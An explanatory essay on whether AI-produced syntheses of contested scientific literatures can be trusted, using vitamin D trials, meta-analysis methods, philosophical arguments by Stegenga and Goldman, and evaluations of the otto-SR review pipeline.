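# Trusting AI-produced syntheses of contested scientific literatures

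## How a scientific literature is reviewed and what AI now does

An AI synthesis is an account of what a body of research shows, written wholly or mainly by an AI system. Researchers now routinely ask for such syntheses, including on questions where published studies disagree. Human reviewers have dealt with these disagreements for decades. Their most careful procedure is the systematic review, in which they fix the question, search and selection rules in advance and report how they applied each. Most tests of AI syntheses use a finished human systematic review as the standard.

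One typical disputed question is whether vitamin D supplements prevent colds, flu and other acute respiratory infections. Laboratory work gives reasons to expect a benefit, and people with little vitamin D in their blood catch more infections. But randomised trials, which assign people to the supplement or a placebo by chance, have had conflicting results. *Vitamin D supplementation to prevent acute respiratory infections* (Jolliffe, Camargo and colleagues, 2025) covers forty placebo-controlled trials with 61,589 participants. In one small trial, 4 of 24 people on vitamin D had an infection, against 11 of 24 on placebo. In an American trial of adults with asthma, infections were more common in the vitamin D group (55% against 45%). In D-Health, an Australian trial that supplied 16,000 of the participants, the two groups hardly differed (65.7% and 66.4%).

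### Why studies of one question disagree

Some of this spread arises because the trials tested slightly different things. Participants ranged in age from newborn to 100, and their average vitamin D level at the start ranged from 18.9 nanomoles per litre, a serious deficiency, to 90.9, which is plenty. Some trials gave a dose every day and others a large dose every three months. The definition of infection also varied. An Afghan trial counted pneumonia that showed on a chest X-ray, an Italian one counted ear infections that a doctor had diagnosed, and several others counted colds that participants reported themselves.

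Chance also explains some of the variation between trials, since a few colds can greatly change the result of a trial with 24 people in each group. Bias, unlike chance, does not shrink as a trial grows. In one trial 37% of the participants dropped out, and in another 52% failed to complete all the symptom questionnaires, so the people counted may differ from those who started. Some results never reach a journal, and if disappointing results go unpublished more often, the published record makes the treatment look better than it is.

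Study design matters too, and researchers still dispute it in the vitamin D literature. Wang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Vitamin D Supplementation on Hospitalizations for Infection*, argue that D-Health was bound to find nothing because most of its participants already had enough vitamin D. They followed 185,809 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Among those with low levels, a difference in vitamin D as large as the one D-Health produced was associated with 15% fewer hospital admissions for infection. But the study was observational, so nobody assigned the vitamin D. People with low levels were also more often obese and more often smokers, and the adjustments for such differences may not have fully removed their effects. Jolliffe and colleagues found no clear benefit in the trials, even for participants who started with the lowest levels. However, they counted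 infections of any severity rather than hospital admissions, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

### The steps of a systematic review

A review begins with a protocol, a written plan that the reviewers register publicly before they see the results. This keeps them from changing the rules once they know which studies would help their case. The central part of the protocol is the eligibility criteria, the rules for which studies count as evidence. Reviewers in medicine usually write these under four headings: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). For vitamin D, the population was people of any age, the intervention was vitamin D for any length of time, the comparison was a placebo or a lower dose, and the outcome was acute respiratory infection. The reviewers also required trials to be randomised and double-blind, meaning that neither participants nor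 staff know who receives which treatment.

The search comes next. Jolliffe and colleagues were updating a review from 2021, so they searched six databases and registers only for newer work and found 1,657 records. After removing 757 duplicates, they had 900 to screen. Screening means deciding which studies meet the criteria, normally from titles and abstracts first and then from the full text of those that remain. Six trials met the criteria.

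The reviewers accepted a trial only if it had named respiratory infection in advance as an outcome and had recorded infections as they happened, reasoning that such trials miss fewer infections. This rule excluded 54 records, nine times as many as passed. The rule is sensible, but a different team could have defended a looser one and ended up with a different body of evidence.

Reviewers next extract the data, copying from each study the numbers and details that the analysis needs. *A comprehensive guide to conduct a systematic review and meta-analysis* recommends that two people do this independently and then settle their differences. The vitamin D reviewers asked the trial teams for the data directly, but the teams for three of the six new trials never supplied any. Reviewers then judge each study's risk of bias, using a checklist that covers blinding, missing participants, selective reporting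 and similar issues. The vitamin D reviewers rated the risk as unclear in five trials and low in the rest. Two of them had worked on six of the trials, so two colleagues rated those.

After pooling the results, reviewers write up what they did, and most follow a reporting standard called PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses). Its best-known element is a flow diagram that shows the number of records at each stage, from the search to the final set. Rethlefsen and Page (2022) explain in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* that, under an extension of the standard, reviewers are also asked to report the number of records from each source. *PRISMA2020*, a paper about software for drawing the diagrams, describes how the 2020 version added the number of records removed before screening, including any that automation tools marked as ineligible, and the number of full texts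 that reviewers wanted but could not get.

For vitamin D, the diagram accounts for all 894 rejected records. It lists 750 as not relevant, 81 as review articles and 54 as failing the outcome rule, and gives narrower reasons for the other nine. This is more than most summaries of research offer, but a reader cannot tell from the diagram whether the 750 records were rejected correctly.

### Recall, precision and specificity

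Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. A system that discards every record is 99% accurate, because it is right about the 9,900 irrelevant ones, but it has found no relevant studies. Evaluators of screening therefore use other measures. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the relevant studies that the system kept, here zero. Specificity is the share of the irrelevant records that it discarded, here 100%. Precision is the share of the kept records that are relevant. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) mapped 222 evaluations of AI review tools and found 51 that reported "recall" and 50 that reported "sensitivity".

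*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, from July 2026, gives ranges for AI-assisted screening in earlier evaluations: 87.8% to 95.8% for sensitivity and 44.2% to 80.9% for specificity. Newer models may well do better. Applied to the 10,000 records, the two ends of those ranges look like this:

| Screening system | Relevant kept (of 100) | Irrelevant kept (of 9,900) | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
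|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discards everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 99% |
| Low end of both ranges | 88 | 5,524 | 87.8% | 1.6% | 45% |
| High end of both ranges | 96 | 1,891 | 95.8% | 4.8% | 81% |

The useless system has the best accuracy in the table. With low precision, a reviewer must spend time reading the 1,891 irrelevant records, but that reading corrects the error. Low recall is worse, because nobody looks again at a study the system excluded. Recall is also harder to measure, because calculating it requires the true number of relevant studies, which nobody knows in a real review.

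### Pooling the results

Meta-analysis combines the results of several studies statistically by reducing each study to one number and averaging those numbers. Jolliffe and colleagues used the odds ratio, which is the odds of infection on vitamin D divided by the odds on placebo. The odds are the number of people who had an infection divided by the number who did not. A ratio below 1 favours vitamin D. In the trial with 24 people in each group, the ratio is (4/20) ÷ (11/13), or 0.24.

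A plain average would let that trial count as much as D-Health. Lumping all the participants together as if they had joined one giant trial fails for another reason, which Cochrane, an international network that produces health reviews, stresses in its teaching slides: it breaks the randomisation, because it compares treated people in one trial with untreated people in another. The usual solution is a weighted average. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, give the standard form:

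pooled estimate = Σ(wᵢ × Yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Yᵢ is the result of study i (or its logarithm, for odds ratios), and SEᵢ is its standard error, which measures imprecision and shrinks as a study gets larger. Each study's weight is the inverse of its variance. Under this formula, D-Health would count about 420 times as much as the 48-person trial.

These weights belong to a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. That is a strong assumption when some trials enrolled infants and others pensioners. A random-effects model lets the true effect vary between studies around an average, with a variance written τ² (tau squared), and the weights become wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). Adding the same τ² for every study makes the weights more equal. In the published vitamin D analysis, which used this model, D-Health has 13.22% of the weight and the 48-person trial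 has 0.22%, a ratio of 60 instead of the 420 under a fixed-effect model. Small trials therefore gain influence, which is a drawback when they are the ones under suspicion.

Heterogeneity is variation between study results beyond what chance would produce, and the common measure of it is I². The calculation starts from Q, which adds up how far each study lies from the pooled estimate, using the fixed-effect weights:

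Q = Σwᵢ(Yᵢ − pooled estimate)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q × 100%, where k is the number of studies

If the studies' results differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1. The forty vitamin D trials have an I² of 26.4%, which means Q is about 53, compared with the 39 expected by chance. Roughly a quarter of the variability between the results therefore reflects something other than chance. Because I² is a proportion, it does not show how far apart the true effects are. For that, Deeks and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. The published weights imply a τ² of about 0.007 and a 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.8 to 1.1, so vitamin D could have a useful benefit in some settings and none in others.

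The pooled odds ratio was 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.88 to 1.00. About half of the people on placebo had an infection, so 0.94 would mean a drop of around one and a half percentage points. In 2021 the same group had reported 0.92, with an interval of 0.86 to 0.99. The estimate changed little, but the upper limit reached 1.00, so the reported result changed from a significant protective effect to no significant effect. The reviewers also found that smaller trials tended to show more benefit, which can happen when small trials with unwelcome results are missing, so they downgraded the quality of the evidence to moderate.

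### What AI systems do in this process

A systematic review takes about 67 weeks on average, according to earlier research that Harasgama and colleagues cite, and many are out of date by the time they are published. This delay is the main reason for using AI to do the work. AI is used in at least three quite different ways, and test results for one do not carry over to the others.

A chatbot answering from memory composes its reply from patterns its language model learned in training, without running a search. A reader can inspect only the answer, because there is no list of records behind it and no discarded set (the records that a system found and then left out). Answers produced this way are notorious for fabricated citations, which are references to works that do not exist.

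A research agent, often labelled "deep research", searches the web or an index of papers, reads some of the results, often searches again, and writes a report with links. Tay, an academic librarian who tests such tools, found in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* (2026) that most of the academic ones ran a fixed internal routine and had trouble with tasks that did not fit it. Tay also notes that a keyword search returns an exact set of matches, which a reviewer can count, while a search by similarity of meaning returns only the top results from a ranking. Such a search gives no stable count of the matching records that reviewers report in a PRISMA diagram.

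A pipeline that follows a review protocol takes a defined set of records, applies written eligibility criteria to each one and stores every decision. Some pipelines, such as otto-SR, use language models for most of a review. More commonly, AI does one step and people do the rest. Pipelines are also becoming harder to distinguish from agents. For example, Tay has built a tool on two coding agents that develops searches for the medical database PubMed, logs each decision and enforces checks in ordinary code. Tay thinks such checks make most of the fabrication risk manageable. That seems right for whether a reference exists, which code can look up, but code can only confirm that the system made a judgement about whether a study belongs in the review, not that the judgement was correct.

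It is hard to say how many people use each arrangement, because the headline survey figures mix chatbots with agents. Library Learning Space (2026) reported a survey by the company Research Solutions in which 58% of more than 400 research professionals used AI tools daily or several times a day. The figure was lower for the narrower use of finding content. In *AI for content discovery and submission decisions* (2025), a Springer Nature report, 23% of researchers used AI tools for this purpose, while 65% used specialist search engines such as Google Scholar.

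Documented use inside formal reviews is much rarer. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* (Abogunrin, Liu and Higuchi Zerbini, 2026) searched up to September 2025 and found 111 health reviews that reported using AI to carry out the review. Screening titles and abstracts accounted for 88 of the 134 uses, and no tool worked fully on its own. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews with explicit AI disclosure* (Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 systematic reviews with an AI disclosure statement, 92% of which had used the tools only for writing. Both counts rely on authors disclosing their use of AI, and both searches ended in 2025, so actual use is probably much higher now. Research on the tools has grown faster than their documented use. *Leveraging artificial intelligence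 for evidence synthesis* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt, 2026) cites a running catalogue that held more than 1,000 studies by May 2026 and describes that evidence as highly fragmented, with different models tried on different steps, often on small samples.

### The claims inside "the AI has resolved this field"

An AI system might review the vitamin D literature and report that the question is settled and that supplements do not prevent respiratory infections. This report contains five claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

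1. The system found the studies. The human reviewers searched six sources and asked colleagues about further trials, and still lacked data from three eligible trials with 3,252 participants. Two of those trials were unpublished. A system that sees only open web pages starts from a worse position.

2. It kept the right ones. Relaxing the rule about outcomes named in advance would reopen the case of 54 records. An AI system that applies some other rule, or applies this one unevenly, is summarising a different literature, and the final paragraph will look the same either way.

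3. It read them correctly. Published reviews slip here as well. *From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion*, a review from August 2026, describes the vitamin D update as having incorporated six additional trials. The update identified six and had data from three.

4. It weighed them well. A tally of trials for and against would let 48 people cancel out 16,000. Size is not enough either, because a large trial in people who already have plenty of vitamin D may reveal little about people who lack it.

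5. It stated the right confidence. An interval of 0.88 to 1.00 does not show that vitamin D has no effect; it stretches from a modest benefit to none. Among children aged 1 to 15 the odds ratio was 0.74, with an interval that excluded 1, but a formal test did not establish that the effect depends on age. "Probably little or no benefit for most people, with children and the severely deficient still open to argument" is a fair reading of all this, and it is some distance from "resolved".

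## Theoretical arguments about checking a review of a disputed field

Two teams can follow every step of a systematic review correctly and still report opposite results. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued this about human reviewers in *Is meta-analysis the platinum standard of evidence?* (2011), years before language models could do any of the work. Rankings of medical evidence usually put meta-analysis at the top, above single randomised trials. Its defenders expect it to bring people who disagree towards the same conclusion, which Stegenga calls constraint, and to keep reviewers' own leanings out of the result, which he calls objectivity. Stegenga thinks meta-analysis fails to provide constraint because it lacks objectivity, since reviewers have to make too many judgement calls to reach the final number.

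### The choices a reviewer has to make

The largest choice is which studies to include. Reviewers must decide how much the participants may differ, how hard to look for unpublished work, and whether to admit non-randomised studies. Stegenga cites an analysis of antidepressants for depressed children. In the published trials, the benefits of some drugs outweighed the risks, but this was no longer true once the analysts added the unpublished trials. Cochrane's handbook advised reviewers not to combine randomised and non-randomised studies. Stegenga objects that this discards evidence, since three randomised trials that show a benefit should persuade us more if fifty observational studies agree with them than if fifty contradict them.

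Reviewers also choose how to express an effect, and that choice can create or remove a conflict between studies without any new evidence. Suppose that in one study, 1 of 2 treated people and 1 of 4 untreated people recover, while in another, 6 of 8 treated and 3 of 8 untreated people do. The studies agree if the reviewer compares ratios, because treatment doubles the chance of recovery in both. They disagree if the reviewer compares differences, because treatment raises that chance by 25 percentage points in the first study and 37.5 in the second.

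A review team also has to judge the quality of each study. Stegenga reports an experiment in which Jüni and colleagues applied 25 quality scales to the same 17 trials, and the combined effects differed by up to 117%. In another, five reviewers rated 163 trial reports with the same tool and agreed poorly. A team can avoid choosing a scale by using the standard meta-analysis weights, which depend only on each study's standard error, but it still has to decide whether to include weak trials.

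The last choice on Stegenga's list is whether to average over everyone or within subgroups. The objection is weaker here because Cochrane already tells reviewers not to lump participants together.

Such conflicts do occur. One issue of the *British Medical Journal* carried two meta-analyses on whether a common class of antidepressants is linked to suicide attempts, one reporting no association and the other a fairly strong one. Two reviews by employees of private companies found no link between formaldehyde and leukaemia, while two by academic and government researchers found a raised risk. In one company review, the researchers attributed their disagreement with one of the other reviews to the selection of studies. This slightly weakens Stegenga's claim that reviewers reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence, but it supports the point about selection.

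### Six studies, three answers

A small invented example shows how little it takes. Six studies test the same treatment, and positive numbers favour it.

| Study | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The true effect may well vary between studies, so a random-effects model is appropriate. The most familiar formula for estimating its τ² is DerSimonian and Laird's, which uses the fixed-effect weights:

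τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)

With all six studies, Q is 17.64 and k − 1 is 5, which gives a τ² of 0.032. Adding τ² to each study's variance gives weights of about 24 for the four more precise studies and 18.5 for the other two. The weighted average is 0.175. Its standard error is one over the square root of the summed weights, or 0.087, so the 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.345 and just excludes zero.

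Now suppose studies 1 and 2 used questionnaires that participants filled in themselves, and studies 4 and 5 lasted only a month. One reviewer includes only studies whose outcomes were confirmed by a doctor, while another requires at least three months of treatment. Either rule would look sensible in a protocol.

| Studies pooled | I² | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 72% | 0.175 | 0.005 to 0.345 |
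| Without 1 and 2 | 25% | 0.045 | −0.09 to 0.18 |
| Without 4 and 5 | 25% | 0.305 | 0.17 to 0.44 |

The first reviewer would report no clear effect and the second a solid benefit, and neither would have made a mistake. Each smaller pool also has a lower I² than the full set, because the exclusions removed much of the disagreement between studies. A reader who takes a low I² as a sign of a trustworthy review would therefore prefer either smaller pool to the full analysis, which shows the conflict.

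The interval also depends on how it is calculated. The Hartung-Knapp method, which many statisticians prefer when there are few studies, gives an interval of −0.04 to 0.39 for all six. The estimate is still 0.175, but the interval now includes zero.

### Replies to Stegenga

Defenders of meta-analysis have three main remedies, one of which is to fix the protocol in advance. This stops reviewers from choosing the questionnaire rule after seeing how it affects the result, but two honest teams could still register different rules.

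Sensitivity analysis goes further, because the reviewers repeat the calculation under other reasonable choices and report how much the answer changes. In the example, dropping study 1, 2 or 3 takes the lower end of the interval below zero, while dropping any one of the others does not. A reader who saw those six recalculations would know that the headline result depends on single studies. Explicit weighting has a similar benefit. If reviewers publish each study's weight and the reason for it, a reader who disagrees can try other weights and see how the result changes.

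Holman (2019), in *In defense of meta-analysis*, disputes the claim that meta-analysis lacks constraint. Holman argues that a method lacks constraint only if people who apply it properly get clearly different results, so a miscalculated effect would not count against meta-analysis. Holman examined two conflicting reviews of trials that compared antidepressants with active placebos, substances that cause similar side effects but do not treat the illness. One review coded outcomes inconsistently, counting a patient rated "moderately improved" as a success in one trial and a failure in another. A careful reader can find this error. Holman also points to the method's record. Doctors prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriage from 1950 to 1970, and a meta-analysis of the trials would have ended its use after 1954.

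Stegenga anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that reviewers can do meta-analysis better or worse, but says some of the choices are arbitrary, so reporting them more openly cannot settle which is right. The six studies support his point, since no error explains the gap between 0.045 and 0.305. Open reporting still helps, because it lets the reader see that the dispute is about questionnaires, which people can investigate.

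Stegenga's alternative comes from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill. To argue that smoking causes lung cancer, Hill combined different kinds of reasons, such as the strength of the association, whether heavier smokers were at greater risk, and whether a biological mechanism was plausible. This approach uses evidence that a meta-analysis ignores. But Stegenga admits that it requires at least as much judgement, so it does not solve the problem of reviewers who disagree.

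AI makes sensitivity analysis much easier. A pipeline could apply thirty versions of the eligibility criteria to the same records in an afternoon, which no human team would attempt. But it would also let someone try thirty versions and publish only the one whose result they liked, so readers need a record of every run.

### Conflicting reviews in practice

A dispute in education illustrates these choices. A growth mindset is the belief that anyone's intelligence can improve through hard work, and schools have spent millions of dollars teaching it. According to The Hechinger Report, *Psychological Bulletin* published two meta-analyses of growth mindset programmes online in the autumn of 2022, and they reached opposite conclusions. The favourable one was *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions* (Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues, 2022).

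In *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, a reply to critics of their unfavourable review, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023) explain why it differed from the review by Burnette's team. They say that Burnette's team tested two moderators, meaning study features that might change the size of the effect, and found effects ranging from negative to positive. Macnamara and Burgoyne had tested eleven, all registered in advance, and had graded each study against a list of best practices. They report that the literature did poorly by that standard, and that 94% of the interventions had confounds, so something besides the mindset lesson could explain a difference between the groups. They also found that positive results were two and a half times as likely when researchers had a known financial incentive to report them, and that better studies tended to find less benefit. This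 is one side's account of the other's work, but it traces the disagreement to how much a study's quality should count, as Stegenga would expect.

Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) mainly criticise the unfavourable review in *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*. They complain that meta-analysts often ask only whether an intervention works, when its effects differ from one group to another. Macnamara told KQED, a public broadcaster, that their claims did not "hold up to scrutiny". KQED also described another commentary, in which two educational psychologists questioned what "growth mindset" means. An AI system that retrieved only one of the two meta-analyses could have given either answer, depending on which one it found, and cited a respectable source for it.

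More reviews do not necessarily help. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of research, wrote the 2016 critique *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*. He told KQED that 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for major depression had appeared within seven years, and that about 80% had industry funding or some other conflict of interest with the drugs' manufacturers. In heart medicine, *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews* cites a count of 57 meta-analyses on a single question about one class of blood thinners, excluding reviews without a comprehensive search.

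Repeated reviews also do not reliably correct one another. *Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* describes how Milton Packer went through 14 meta-analyses on the topic and found numerous errors in how data from the original trials were obtained, extracted and analysed.

Deliberately repeating a review can be more useful. Large organisations, including the World Health Organization, recommended regular deworming for children in affected areas, and a Cochrane review that found no important benefit met wide opposition. According to *PROTOCOL: When and how to replicate systematic reviews*, a second, independent team then repeated the review and confirmed its finding. The free choices Stegenga describes did not lead the two teams to conflicting results, even on a heated subject. However, their agreement mainly shows that the first team handled the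 evidence soundly. If the underlying trials shared a flaw, it could have affected both reviews.

### Goldman's novice

Most people who read an AI synthesis cannot redo the review. They are like the novice in Goldman's *Experts* (2001), who hears two experts disagree and has no opinion on the subject that they trust enough to decide between them. Even a specialist is partly a novice here, because they have not read the hundreds of records that the system screened. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was really there and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence that might similarly help a novice assess experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and past record. An AI synthesis changes the value of each kind of evidence.

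Arguments can help a novice in two ways. Directly, the novice may follow the reasoning and see that the premises are true. This is hard because many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. Indirectly, the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman distrusted the related signs of speed and smoothness, which debaters and coached witnesses can learn. These signs are almost useless with a language model, which can answer any objection quickly and fluently whether or not the review was sound. But the direct route has become easier when a synthesis links each claim to a passage, because a novice can check that the paper exists and contains the passage, though not whether the study deserved the weight it was given.

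Interests and biases are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI system receives no consultancy fees, but its developer has commercial interests, and the user may have hinted at the answer they wanted. The bigger worry is that the system inherits bias from the literature. If it summarises the antidepressant reviews Ioannidis counted, it takes on their slant, which its own disclosure statement would not reveal. Goldman thought novices would find a bias shared by a whole field harder to detect than a personal one, and a shared bias is the kind an AI synthesis is most likely to pass on.

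Assessors often express their judgement of human experts through degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark score or a published evaluation. A licensed doctor changes slowly, but a company can replace the model behind a product overnight, so an evaluation supports trust only in the version and task tested. If another language model did the grading, a good score amounts to agreement between systems.

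Goldman suggests that an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence about whether to trust that expert. Novices can check some of the expert's old answers, even without the expertise to have answered the questions themselves, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be obvious to anyone later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell.

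Disputed literatures rarely reach a clear resolution, but sometimes a large trial settles a question that smaller ones had left open. An evaluator can then check what a system concludes from the smaller trials alone. AI systems are easier to test this way than human experts, because an evaluator can run one system on hundreds of old questions under identical conditions, while few human reviewers finish more than a few dozen reviews in a career. The main threat to such a test is leakage, which occurs when the answer was in the system's training data or the system can find it online. Settled questions may also have been easier than those still in dispute, so a system that does well on them may not do as well on open ones.

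### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between experts is the source that weakens most. It is tempting to put the same question to three AI systems and trust the answer they share. Goldman's mathematics shows when this works. Let H be a claim such as "the supplement prevents infections", and suppose that system A reports H. The strength of that evidence is a ratio:

P(A reports H, if H is true) / P(A reports H, if H is false)

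When system B reports H too, the ratio is multiplied by a second one:

P(B reports H, if A does and H is true) / P(B reports H, if A does and H is false)

Suppose source A reports hypothesis H 80% of the time when H is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A's report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone who started out undecided should now be 80% confident in H. If source B also reports H, is equally reliable and errs independently of A, the combined ratio is 16 and confidence rises to 94%. But if B repeats A's report 90% of the time whether H is true or false, B's agreement has a ratio of 1 and confidence stays at 80%. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. The extreme case is a guru's followers, whose agreement adds no evidence to the guru's word, however many of them there are.

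Real AI systems probably fall in between. They learn from much of the same public text, and research agents often search the same indexes, so a prominent but mistaken review can mislead several of them at once. If B agreed with A 95% of the time when H was true and 80% when it was false, the second opinion would raise confidence in H only from 80% to 83%. To estimate these agreement rates, an evaluator has to measure how often two systems make the same mistake on questions with known answers, because the rates can't be learned by reading the systems' answers alone.

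The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, thinks Goldman's focus on independence is too narrow. Scientists who divide up a problem depend heavily on one another and often reach better conclusions than people working alone. People who work separately can also all use the same faulty method, and then their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion. Miller proposes instead that a consensus deserves trust when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, common bias or convenience does, and he gives three conditions that make this likely.

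The people who agree must mean the same thing and accept the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is a 1994 United Nations document on population. On one account, it won agreement because terms such as "family planning" were left open to interpretation. The growth mindset dispute has a similar weakness. Two AI syntheses that both reported that vitamin D "works" would have it too if "works" meant fewer colds in one and fewer hospital admissions in the other.

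Different kinds of evidence must also appear to support the same conclusion, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. This matters especially for an AI synthesis, because the contrary evidence may be among the sources the AI discarded, which readers of the final text never see.

Finally, the group must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemical analysis, but with all the research partly funded by tobacco companies. The agreement between the two kinds of evidence would then no longer reassure anyone. For AI syntheses, the equivalent is a mix of developers, training data, search tools and human reviewers, as well as variety among the people who did the original studies.

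Diversity does not guarantee a correct consensus, because different biases can favour the same wrong answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies made more from lifelong antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These influences were separate, but they all favoured the acid theory, which was wrong. An AI system asked to summarise the literature of 1975 would have found a strong consensus for that theory.

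### Why counting papers misleads

Studies in a review can share a flaw when they use the same data. Ten papers that analyse UK Biobank, for example, draw on one set of volunteers. If those volunteers differ from the general population in some relevant way, all ten papers share the problem. Treating them as ten independent studies also makes the combined result look more precise than it is.

Suppose that studies 1 and 2 in the six-study example are two reports on the same participants, which is easy to miss when the author lists and titles differ. They should then count as one study, with an effect of about 0.375 and a standard error still around 0.10. The pooled estimate falls from 0.175 to 0.13 and the interval becomes −0.05 to 0.31, so the benefit was statistically significant only because the same participants were counted twice.

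Even independent papers can mislead as a group when disappointing results go unpublished. Most published effects are too large for this reason, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, and collecting more papers of the same kind only narrows the confidence interval around an inflated estimate. Reviews also overlap, so an AI system that cites five meta-analyses may be citing one set of trials five times.

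### What theory leaves to measurement

These arguments imply that for readers to check an AI synthesis, the system must provide its eligibility criteria, the records it excluded and why, and the result under other defensible criteria. It should also identify studies that share participants. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) warns that machines that carry out research could "automate error" and similarly calls for complete provenance, a full record of where each result came from. Someone also has to test the synthesis system on questions whose answers could not have been available to it.

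These arguments cannot establish how often AI syntheses go wrong. Stegenga writes that meta-analysis often fails to constrain opinion, but later concedes that his cases show only that reviewers can reach contradictory conclusions. The six invented studies are close to the line by design, and if all six had found effects near 0.40, no exclusion would have changed the verdict. Goldman's ratios require error rates, which have to come from tests of particular systems and may change with the next model.

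## Comparisons of complete AI reviews with finished human reviews

The most direct way to find out how often AI syntheses go wrong is to give a system a question that human reviewers have already answered and compare the results. Three large projects have done this since 2025, but they set the AI different tasks and marked it by different rules, which accounts for much of the gap between their results. The otto-SR paper reports that its pipeline found more of the relevant studies than pairs of human researchers did, and copied the data more accurately. In AgentSLR, a test on reviews of dangerous pathogens, no model averaged above 0.67 out of 1 for the details it extracted. In SciConBench, which marks the final conclusion, the best agent in the original test scored 0.337.

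### Screening and extraction with the search already done

Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues first posted *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* in June 2025 and have revised it since. Their system, otto-SR, starts from search results that the user uploads. According to the otto-SR web page *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs to text, GPT-4.1 does the screening and o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models date from early 2025, so a version with current models would probably do better.

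The team compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers working in pairs.

| Task | Material | otto-SR | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening: specificity | same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, otto-SR would miss about 3 of every 100 relevant studies, and the human pairs would miss about 18. In a third test, which had no human comparison, otto-SR rated the risk of bias in 345 studies. Its ratings agreed almost perfectly with the reference ratings on the checklist for randomised trials (0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), and less well on the checklist for diagnostic test studies (0.74).

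For screening, the team treated the original reviewers' final decisions as correct. For extraction and risk of bias, blinded adjudicators first rechecked the original answers, which makes it less likely that a system is marked down for avoiding a human mistake.

The human score for screening is surprisingly low. Elicit, a company that sells a competing tool, reports 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity for pairs of human reviewers screening abstracts. The difference is probably due in part to the stage of the review. The otto-SR comparison used decisions made after reading the full text, whereas reviewers screening abstracts can keep every doubtful one for a second look, so they miss very little but let through a lot of irrelevant material. Whether an AI screens better than two humans therefore depends heavily on which humans it is compared with and what they had to decide.

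In the last test, the team used otto-SR to reproduce and update a whole issue of twelve Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. In a May 2026 conference abstract of the same title, Cao reports that this took two days and estimates, without a timed comparison, that it equals about twelve work-years of ordinary reviewing. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64. In an earlier abstract, the team reported a median of two likely missed studies per review, so a few reviews must account for most of the 50 extra studies. Some of these may have been published after the original searches, since the team was updating the reviews as well as repeating them.

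otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. If that range was calculated with the default formula in common statistical software, three of the twelve reviews lost at least one eligible study. According to a project page by Cao (2025), the system correctly identified all 64 of the original studies, so the lost studies were presumably among the additional ones.

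Pairs of human reviewers then checked the discrepancies, and the meta-analyses used the corrected data. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. These results therefore reflect the work of both otto-SR and the human reviewers. A very small change in an estimate can also change its statistical significance, as happened for vitamin D.

In *Nature*'s June 2025 coverage of the preprint, excerpted by the librarian Price (2025), Justin Clark of Bond University said that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". It did not design the review, search for studies, judge their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Clark expected existing reviews to be updated automatically within a couple of years, but thought a system that could produce a review from scratch would take longer.

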